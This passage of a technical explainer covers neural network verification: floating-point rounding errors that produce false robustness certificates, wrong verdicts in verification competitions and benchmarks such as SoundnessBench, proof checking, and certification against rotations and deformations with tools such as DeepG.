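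| β-CROWN, 64-bit, CPU | missed | passed | missed | missed | passed |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit, GPU | missed | passed | missed | missed | passed |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | passed | missed | missed | passed |

All ten missed two of the four new tests. ERAN's four analyses did better than the others on the harder order network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, perhaps because ERAN's intervals happened to be wider. The last column matches ERAN's documentation. DeepZ and DeepPoly, which don't use a solver, passed, but RefinePoly, which adds a solver to DeepPoly, failed.

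The precision result is the more worrying of the two universal failures. Most of the verifiers calculated in double precision, but the network misbehaved in single precision, which is a common way to run a network. The hardest order network never misbehaved in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because listing every order that a complex system might use is very difficult.

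### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

These networks were malicious by design. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually far too small to change the answer. For example, single-precision numbers near 5 are about 0.0000005 apart. Property B of the small example network (x11 ≤ 5.2) holds with a margin of 0.2, roughly 400,000 times that spacing.

Murray measured the risk on real networks, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. It certifies an image if every margin is greater than L·ε, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs, and ε is measured in Euclidean distance. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

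Murray did find false certificates for single-precision networks built in the ordinary way for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no counterexamples. The search could have missed some, but there is good reason to expect few, because rounding error would have to exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which L·ε overestimates the real change in the margin.

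Rounding errors are larger at lower precision. In half precision, which keeps only 11 significant bits, the false certificates appeared at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009.

The results change if an attacker controls the weights. Murray altered the three networks to make their rounding errors much larger, with little effect on their accuracy. The MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. At the standard radius, the certifier certified 9,549 of that network's 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false.

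The risk from rounding therefore depends on where the network came from. It is small for a team certifying a network it trained itself, unless the proven margin is close to zero. Results with margins that small can change with the hardware, as some counterexamples in the verification competition do. A team using a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network can't assume the errors are small.

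### Fixing the implementation

One way to close the gap is to fix the order of operations, precision and rounding that the deployed program uses. Bound propagation that follows them step by step is then practically sound, by the first result of Szász and colleagues. The verifier must then account for every relevant detail of the software and hardware, and its certificate is valid only for that setup. *TAO* mentions tools that work out a system's order of additions by measuring it, and libraries that always give the same result. The libraries make networks slower and take considerable engineering effort.

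Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem by storing each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard also recommend quantized networks, which use low-precision whole numbers. The certificate must then apply to the quantized network, because converting the weights can change the outputs.

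### Adding a proven error bound to the margin

Murray's own method keeps floating point and requires a larger margin. Let m be the margin that the deployed network computes for an image x. The method certifies the image if

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing class. E₁ limits how far rounding can move the margin at x itself, and E₂ does the same for every other input in the ball. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at another input x', and finally to the computed margin at x'. These steps cost E₁, L·ε and E₂ respectively. The detour through exact arithmetic is necessary because a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can move its output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are extremely close.

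To find E₁ and E₂, Murray bounds the accumulated error Dₖ after each layer k:

Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ, with D₀ = 0.

The factor αₖ limits how much the layer can magnify earlier errors, and βₖ limits the new ones. The new errors come mostly from sums of products. If a sum has n products, its rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 784 products, the first factor is about 0.00005. The formula is valid for any order of addition, which avoids the search for the worst order. It requires that no number exceeds the format's maximum, so the method checks this at every layer.

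The error bound can be much larger than the actual error. To tighten it, Murray also runs the network in double precision on the same image before deployment and measures how much the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones. The double-precision run has rounding errors too, but their proven bound is tiny.

The table compares this version of Murray's certifier with GPUPoly. It gives certified accuracy in percent, with a separate column for each precision the deployed network might use. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, in versions with 62 and 47 classes.

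| Network | Murray, double | Murray, single | GPUPoly, double | GPUPoly, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

In double precision, neither tool loses any certificates when it accounts for rounding. In single precision, accounting for rounding lowers the certified accuracy of Murray's certifier by about one percentage point or less on four of the networks and by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10. Without the extra measurements, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 16.96 percent.

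GPUPoly's single-precision results are poor partly because it also runs its own analysis in single precision. Murray tried a modified version that runs the analysis in double precision but accounts for single-precision errors in the network's products. It reached 96.73 percent on MNIST but only 3.00 percent on CIFAR-10, even though it still ignored part of the rounding in the network's additions.

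Comparing results within each tool is safer than comparing the two tools. GPUPoly had the easier task because the perturbation sets it certified were smaller and lay entirely inside Murray's. But the networks had been trained for Lipschitz-based certification, which probably favoured Murray's method.

The standard version of ERAN always passes double-precision weights and inputs to GPUPoly, so its certificates cover a double-precision network. If a user then deploys the network in single precision, the deployed program has no formal guarantee. Murray had to modify ERAN to get certificates for single precision.

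Murray's method certified nothing in half precision, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and at that length the bound on a half-precision sum's rounding error is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. The certifier also rejected every image at the standard radii on the altered networks. This is safe, but it means the certifier can't distinguish those networks' robust images from the others. Murray checked the mathematics with the Rocq proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it. The theory doesn't yet cover merged operations or code written for particular chips.

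Many of the leading verifiers don't account for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues, however, count the CROWN family's methods as theoretically sound. PyRAT does round its own intervals outward.

Other researchers analyse the floating-point program directly. Manino and colleagues (2025) translate networks into C and check them with general software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. Their benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but Murray reports that the verifiers solve few of its problems. FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool based on mixed-integer programming, also accounts for floating-point execution, but its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

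## Wrong verdicts from verifiers, and proofs that can be checked

The soundness proofs for DeepZ and DeepPoly are about algorithms, but the programs people run also read network files, handle many kinds of layer and move data to and from a graphics processor. A mistake in any of this code can lead to a "verified" verdict on a false property.

Such mistakes are hard to notice because a "verified" verdict usually comes with nothing to check, and for hard problems nobody knows the right answer. If a verifier wrongly reports a violation, anyone can run the network on its counterexample and see the error. Only a counterexample exposes a false proof, and attacks can fail to find one. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*,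 report that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Wrong answers in the verification competition

In 2025 and 2026, the competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing "verified" gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers usually can't penalise a false proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On benchmarks without known counterexamples, such as the vision transformers, a false proof is therefore unlikely to be penalised.

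Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results under two rules. The zero-tolerance rule allowed no error when the organisers reran a counterexample to check that it violated the property. The other rule allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. They added this second rule because rounding made some counterexamples violate the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they hadn't noticed in earlier years. The table gives the number of incorrect results, including missing counterexamples.

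| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Where the increase occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classification |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Indoor images with camera motion |

Each tool got credit for the same number of counterexamples under both rules, so the tolerance affected only which "verified" verdicts counted as wrong. Such a small tolerance probably matters because attacks often stop as soon as the margin reaches zero, which leaves many counterexamples very close to the decision boundary.

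SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, and its developer describes its "verified" verdicts as unsound. It samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones with an optimiser, and treats the range of outputs it has found as the full range. This is an under-approximation, since the true range can be wider. On property C of the example network (x11 ≤ 4.5), a search that got no further than the lower half of the right-hand edge, where x11 = 3, would produce a wrong "verified" verdict.

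NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, went from first to last of five tools on the CIFAR-100 benchmark when the rule changed. It had claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 100 and refuted 29. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140. Its other 171 proofs cover every property that α,β-CROWN didn't refute, including the 71 that α,β-CROWN couldn't decide. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it claimed so many proofs.

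An undetected error also lowers the other tools' scores, because the competition scores each tool relative to the best one on that benchmark. In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points with zero tolerance and the full 1,600 with the tolerance. NNV's claims on CIFAR-100 accounted for 32.1 of the 33.1 missing points, and PyRAT's two errors accounted for the rest.

Tolerances can make a true property look false. In the example network, x11 ≤ 5.000001 holds on the whole input square. But the input (1.000001, 1.000001), which is outside the square by 10⁻⁶ in each coordinate, gives x11 = 5.000004. If the organisers accepted this input as a counterexample, it would contradict a correct proof of the property.

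For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and they ran each one with fixed software versions. A counterexample whose output violates the property exactly can be used to penalise another tool's proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools lose none. The organisers call this a compromise, because their own reference run also has rounding errors.

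Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in 2026, where incorrect results again include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, the older verifier nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which was written with an AI coding tool and finished second, had none.

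### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch false proofs without relying on other verifiers. They train small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. For each network, they take ten random inputs and pick a counterexample for each near a corner of the L∞ ball, where every input value changes by at least 98 percent of ε. One part of the training loss pushes the network to misclassify this point, but only by a small margin, because larger margins made the point easier for attacks to find. The other part is adversarial training on the last 300 perturbations found for each input, because training only on the newest one tended to undo earlier progress.

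They then attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each for PGD. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted across 26 networks. On two networks that they examined more closely, these counterexamples were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from inputs that the network classifies correctly, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

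The benchmark exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which returned wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a distance other than its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct if they share code.

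The 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs for all ten planted counterexamples on one tanh network and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, though neither could run on the vision transformers. After a test exposes a bug, the tool DelBugV can shrink the network that triggers it, which makes the fault easier to locate.

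The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which all 50 properties were false. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as verified and CORA 18, and both tools earned points for these answers under the zero-tolerance rule. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in such cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties, but its team had supplied the benchmark. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties, so a tool can't score well by assuming that every property is false.

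Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logical formulas as networks, also has known answers. Fifty of its 100 formulas have a solution. In 2025, SobolBox gave 33 incorrect results on the benchmark. Its developer then added a separate search mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs. This mode never reports "verified", and SobolBox gave no incorrect results on the benchmark in 2026. However, the benchmark contains only fully connected ReLU networks, so it could not have revealed the pooling bug.

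ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, tests its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether the values lie within the computed bounds. If a bug produced an upper bound of 1 for x7 in the example network, running the input (1, 1) would expose it, because x7 is then 2. This test can catch a bug even when the final verdict is right. But it can miss bugs that the samples don't expose, and ACT had ten incorrect results in 2026.

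### Proofs for an independent checker

Tests can find bugs but can't show that a particular verdict is right. The verifier can also write a proof of each "verified" verdict for a much simpler program to check. A bug in the verifier can then make the proof invalid, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only the checker then has to be verified, instead of a large, highly optimised program. Verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025).

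Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues added proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, and every branch ends with a proof that no counterexample exists in that case. These final proofs use the Farkas lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction.

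Take property B, x11 ≤ 5.2, which we proved earlier by splitting on the sign of x8. In the case x8 ≥ 0, we have x11 = 2·x5 + 1, so a counterexample would need 2·x5 ≥ 4.2. Together with the upper line for x5 and the limits on the inputs, this gives four inequalities:

- x5 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 1
- x1 ≤ 1
- x2 ≤ 1
- −2·x5 ≤ −4.2

Adding twice the first inequality to the other three cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible. In the case x8 ≤ 0, a counterexample would need x5 + x6 ≥ 4.2. Adding the upper lines for x5 and x6 to x1 ≤ 1 and −x5 − x6 ≤ −4.2 gives 0 ≤ −1.2, which is also impossible.

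The proof consists of the split, the multipliers and the derived facts, such as the upper line for x5. The checker first compares the starting constraints with the original problem. It then goes through the tree, checks that each derived fact follows by a permitted rule, and does the additions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If rounding errors or a bug made one of them wrong, the sum would no longer be a contradiction and the checker would warn the user. Another solver can then prove that branch, and its proof can replace the faulty one.

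Bound propagation already computes the multipliers. When DeepPoly substitutes a linear bound for a variable, the variable's coefficient at that point is the multiplier for that bound. A complete proof would also need to justify the intervals that determine each ReLU's linear bounds, so its size grows with the number of unstable neurons and the number of splits.

### The size of proofs and trust in the checker

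A counterexample is a single input, but a proof that a property holds can be far longer because it may need a branch for every combination of signs that the verifier had to consider. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe such proofs as extremely large and look for parts to remove in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). In the example, the case x8 ≥ 0 never uses the upper line for x6, so its proof can leave that line out. Their best method reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but made verification take 7 to 20 percent longer.

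The checker also has to be correct. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou and written in C++, which raised doubts about its floating-point arithmetic and its code. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This let them prove formal guarantees about the checker, including the mathematics behind its use of the Farkas lemma. An earlier description of the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), calls for exact arithmetic and offers several checking modes, because greater reliability usually makes checking slower.

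Only some verifiers can produce proofs so far, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a method built for one verifier can't test the others. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, from the NeuralSAT team, have published their own method for generating and checking proofs, and Elboher and colleagues have extended proof production to verification with abstraction. The competition does not yet require proofs for "verified" verdicts, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

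### Verifying the certifier or its rules

If a certifier is simple enough, one can prove the whole program correct. Tobler and colleagues did this for their certifier, which only has to compare each margin with L·ε. The difficult part is the Lipschitz constant L, which depends on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector).

No program can compute these norms exactly, so it matters whether the approximation is too high or too low. As Murray explains, the common power iteration approaches the norm from below, so it can make L too small and lead to false certificates. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so the program can stop at any step and still have a valid bound. For the first layer of the example network, whose spectral norm is √2, or about 1.41, the successive bounds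 are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48.

Gram iteration in exact fractions is too slow for large networks. Murray runs it in double precision, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result is never too small. This is orders of magnitude faster.

The certifier's simplicity also makes it less precise. In the example network, the spectral norms give L = 2 for the margin in property A, and the margin at (0, 0) is 1. The certifier can therefore prove robustness only at Euclidean distances below 0.5, although the margin is at least 1 everywhere.

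Abstract interpretation offers a middle way, which is to check each abstract transformer automatically. DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable ReLU, for example, is sound if

max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ x ≤ u and l < 0 < u.

For negative x, the right-hand side is never negative because x ≥ l. For positive x, multiplying out reduces the inequality to x ≤ u. An automated solver can check both cases for all values of l, u and x. ConstraintFlow is a language for writing abstract transformers, designed to automate such checks. A successful check covers the rule for every network that uses it, so no individual verdict needs its own proof. But the check applies to the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, and a separate, hand-optimised implementation can still contain mistakes.

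### What a checked proof still assumes

A checked proof applies only to the problem statement given to the checker. If a program converts the network or reads the property incorrectly before verification, the proof may be valid for the wrong network or property. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's original format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different inputs. Version 2.0, introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several languages.

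Users also have to trust the checker, or the theorem prover that verified it, as well as the compiler and the hardware. A proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program, which is why Murray could find false certificates even from Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

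## Certifying rotations, deformations and other structured changes

Even a checked proof covers only the perturbation set in its problem statement, and in most of the experiments so far that set was an L∞ ball. Tilting a camera rotates the whole image, so a pixel next to an edge can go from black to white. If black is 0 and white is 1, an L∞ ball that allows this change needs ε = 1 and therefore contains every possible image. To certify a network against rotation, a verifier needs a set that contains the rotated images and little else.

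### One angle, many pixels

To rotate a digital image, a program calculates where each pixel of the new image lay in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. The common method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, weighting each by (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

Take a black image with one white horizontal line, a single pixel thick, in the row just above the centre. Let A be the pixel in the central row, four columns to the right of the centre. If we rotate the image clockwise by an angle θ, A gets its value from a point 4 sin θ rows above the central row. As θ grows, this point climbs onto the white line and then leaves it on the other side:

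- A = 4 sin θ for θ up to about 14.5°
- A = 2 − 4 sin θ from there to 30°

A second pixel B, two columns from the centre, has the value 2 sin θ over the whole range. Since θ determines both pixels, the pair (A, B) follows a fixed path, which runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) and then straight to (0, 1). The path has no area, but the smallest box around it is the entire unit square. The path also isn't convex. The midpoint between its two ends is (0, 0.5), which no rotation produces because A is 1 when B is 0.5.

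Suppose a classifier's margin is 1.8 − A − B. On the path, A + B never exceeds 1.5, so the margin is at least 0.3 for every rotation up to 30°. But the box includes the point A = B = 1, where the margin is −0.2, so the proof fails.

We can split the range and use a separate box for each piece. Two pieces of 15° aren't enough, because the box for 15° to 30° still allows A to be 0.96 and B to be 1. With three pieces of 10°, the worst box gives a margin of about 0.12, which proves robustness.

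### DeepPoly's rotation experiment

Singh and colleagues used this kind of splitting in the DeepPoly paper. They ran interval arithmetic on the rotation program to get a range for every pixel of the rotated image, then ran DeepPoly on the network with the resulting box as input. The method can also start from a small L∞ ball, and the box then covers every rotation of every image in the ball.

They tested it on one MNIST image of a 3 and a network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45° to 65°. They made four attempts:

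| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle steps per box | Time to compute boxes | Time to analyse network | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The attempt with 10,000 steps bounded many tiny angle ranges separately and merged the results into a single, fairly tight box. It failed because even a tight box around a 110° rotation contains too many images that aren't rotations. The attempt with 220 boxes of half a degree each avoided this problem, but it failed because interval arithmetic over half a degree at a time overestimated the pixel ranges. The successful attempt used 66,000 steps of 1/600 of a degree.

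This took eight minutes for one image on a small network, and we can't judge from one image how often the method succeeds. The method also scales badly with the number of transformation parameters. Two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, would need 220 × 220 = 48,400 boxes at the same resolution.

### DeepG: bounding pixels by lines in the angle

In the small example, A falls as B rises between 15° and 30°, and a box can't express this. Linear bounds in θ can. On that piece,

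A ≤ 0.965 − 0.064(θ − 15) and B ≤ 0.524 + 0.033(θ − 15),

with θ in degrees. The sum is at most about 1.49, which gives a margin of at least 0.31. Similar bounds work from 0° to 15°, so two pieces are now enough.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that computes such bounds for every pixel. The verifier can then treat the angle as the network's input and continue back-substitution from the pixels to the angle. DeepG finds each lower bound in three steps, which the paper illustrates with one pixel of a rotated MNIST digit.

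1. **Fit a line to samples.** At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below all five values with the smallest average gap. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle.
2. **Bound the error between samples.** The line may rise above the true curve at angles that DeepG didn't sample. DeepG computes a limit L on how fast the difference between line and curve can change. On an interval of width w, the difference is then at most its value at the midpoint plus L·w/2. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the largest bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. Here it finds a violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
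3. **Shift the line.** Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

The upper bound works the same way. Sampling affects only how tight the lines are, because the third step makes them sound for any set of samples. Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible lines as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks.

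The experiments compared DeepG with boxes from interval arithmetic. Both methods used DeepPoly as the verifier, the same pieces of the parameter range and about the same computing time. The percentages are out of the images that the network classified correctly among 100 random test images. The attack tried 100 random transformations of each image.

| Dataset | Allowed changes | Attack succeeded | Certified, boxes | Certified, DeepG |
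|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | translation ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

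Boxes fail almost completely once there are two or more parameters. DeepG also weakens when several changes are combined. In the third row, 66 percent of the images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

Balunović and colleagues also tested how much of DeepG's advantage over boxes comes from using linear bounds and how much from treating the transformation as a whole. They wrote DeepPoly-style linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in the transformation and chained them together. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, the chained bounds certified 14 percent of images, boxes certified none and DeepG certified 90 percent. For scaling by up to 4 percent, the figures were 23, 0 and 75 percent, and for shearing by up to 10 percent, they were 12, 0 and 38 percent. Most of DeepG's advantage therefore comes from bounding the finished pixel value directly, so that errors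 don't build up from one operation to the next.

Training also affects how many images can be certified. For two-pixel translations on MNIST, DeepG certified 12 percent of images on an ordinarily trained network, 46.5 percent after training on randomly shifted images and 20.2 percent after training against PGD attacks on pixel values. Combining both methods raised the share to 77 percent. Training on shifted images makes the network more robust to translation, while PGD training makes it more robust to the extra images that the linear bounds include.

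DeepG also worked on a residual network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8 percent standard accuracy. It certified 91.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 2°, compared with 1.3 percent with boxes. The verifier took almost nine minutes per image.

### What a rotation certificate depends on

A rotation certificate applies to one formula for producing rotated images. DeepPoly's rotation program weights each neighbouring pixel by 1 minus its straight-line distance and rescales the weights to add up to 1, instead of using bilinear interpolation. For a point a quarter of a pixel to the side of a white pixel and a quarter above it, with only black pixels around the white one, bilinear interpolation gives 0.56 and DeepPoly's formula gives 0.61. This difference is about 44 times the 0.001 by which pixels could vary in DeepPoly's experiment, so a proof for one formula doesn't automatically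 cover the other.

The rotated image also needs values for the corners, where the original has no pixels, and filling them with black is one of several conventions. When a real object is turned in front of a camera, the sensor records a new photograph instead of interpolating an earlier one. The certificate covers the new photograph only if its pixel values lie within the bounds that the verifier used.

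### Faster bounds and larger networks

Later tools make different trade-offs between tight bounds and many small pieces. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier for graphics processors, now known as FGV. It approximates each operation in the transformation separately and makes up for the lost precision with extremely small pieces. FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier verifiers, which made it fast enough to use during training. The paper also applied it to an autonomous driving network.

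*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten et al., 2024) introduced PWL, which bounds each pixel by several lines instead of one. The bounds can then follow a bend in the curve, so the pieces can stay wide, but the verifier has to handle more constraints.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, kept DeepG's mathematics but rearranged it for graphics processors. The best line through a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so their program, Super-DeepG, tries each sample in turn and calculates the best slope with a formula instead of a linear program. For the error bound, it uses a fixed grid of intervals instead of splitting intervals one at a time. It can then process all the pixels at once.

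The table compares the tools on rotations of up to 30° in either direction. The tools all analyze the same MNIST network, which classifies 98 of the 100 test images correctly.

| Tool | Width of each piece | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.8 s |
| PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s |
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.7 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.1 s |
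| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.4 s |

With 1° pieces, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certify every image that the network gets right. With 6° pieces, PWL's extra lines raise the certified share by five percentage points, but using narrower pieces raises it more. Super-DeepG also runs faster with narrower pieces because it needs far fewer samples and grid intervals per piece. Its 526-fold speedup over DeepG comes partly from hardware, because Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on an ordinary processor. The PWL figures come from the PWL paper.

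Super-DeepG also handles TinyImageNet, which is too large for DeepG and PWL. A network from the 2024 verification competition, which had no special training for geometric changes, classifies 59 of 100 images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18 of the 100 for rotations of up to 5°, 36 for scaling by up to 2 percent and 48 for shearing by up to 2 percent. FGV certified 10 for the rotations, then ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues made its pieces smaller.

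By contrast, on a TinyImageNet network trained with FGV's bounds, FGV certified 13.1 percent of 10,000 test images for the same rotations, in 0.8 seconds each. But the network classifies only 26 percent of unaltered images correctly, so this training reduced accuracy much as certified training for L∞ balls does.

### Deformations without a fixed formula

Rotation, scaling and shear move all the pixels according to one or two numbers. Heat haze or a crumpled page can push different parts of an image in different directions. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, describe such a change by a vector field, which gives each pixel its own displacement. They limit it with two numbers:

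- δ is the largest distance, in pixels, that any pixel may move horizontally or vertically.
- γ is the largest difference allowed between the displacements of two neighbouring pixels, again in either direction.

A translation has γ = 0 because every pixel moves by the same amount. With no limit on γ, each pixel can move independently, and the result can look ragged and unnatural.

If the pixels of a greyscale image can move independently, a box can represent the set of deformed images exactly. Each pixel can take any value found within distance δ of its position, whatever the others do, and Ruoss and colleagues calculate the exact range of these values. If γ limits how much the movements of neighbouring pixels can differ, the box also contains images that no permitted deformation produces.

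Linear bounds on the pixels don't fix this by themselves. In a toy example from the paper, a network's margin is at least q − p − 0.125, where p and q are neighbouring pixels with horizontal displacements v and w. Linear bounds give p ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and q ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, so the margin is at least

0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

With δ = 0.5, both v and w can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and the minimum is −0.125. DeepG's bounds helped because all the pixels shared one angle, but here each pixel has its own parameters. The smoothness limit ties them together. If γ = 0.25, then w − v is at least −0.25, and rewriting the bound as

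0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w − v)

shows that it is at least 0.0625, which completes the proof. On a real network many pixels interact, so the method finds the minimum with a linear program. Ruoss and colleagues published it as part of ERAN.

These are their results for a small convolutional MNIST network trained against PGD attacks, with δ = 0.4:

| Limit γ | Certified with DeepPoly | Certified with a MILP solver |
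|---|---|---|
| none | 6% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 99% |

The rates rise partly because the claim becomes weaker. Any two pixels in an MNIST image are at most 54 steps apart, so with γ = 0.001 their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 pixels. The last row therefore covers little more than translations of up to 0.4 pixels. The row for γ = 0.1 covers much more varied deformations, and the MILP solver certifies about twice as many images as DeepPoly in that row.

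Limiting displacements to less than a pixel also excludes most rotations, since turning an MNIST image by 2° moves its corners by almost half a pixel both horizontally and vertically. Ruoss and colleagues recommend methods such as DeepG for rotations, and suggest that these could be combined with their own method for images that are first deformed and then rotated.

*DeformRS* (2021) certifies robustness to deformations described by vector fields. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds random deformations and takes a vote over the network's answers. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the voting system, not the original network. The method certified 90 percent of MNIST images at a radius of 2 pixels, but this radius limits the combined Euclidean length of all the displacements. Moving all 784 pixels by 2 pixels each would need a radius of 56. Vector fields can describe translations,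 but the radius that the method can certify allows only imperceptible ones.

### Camera motion

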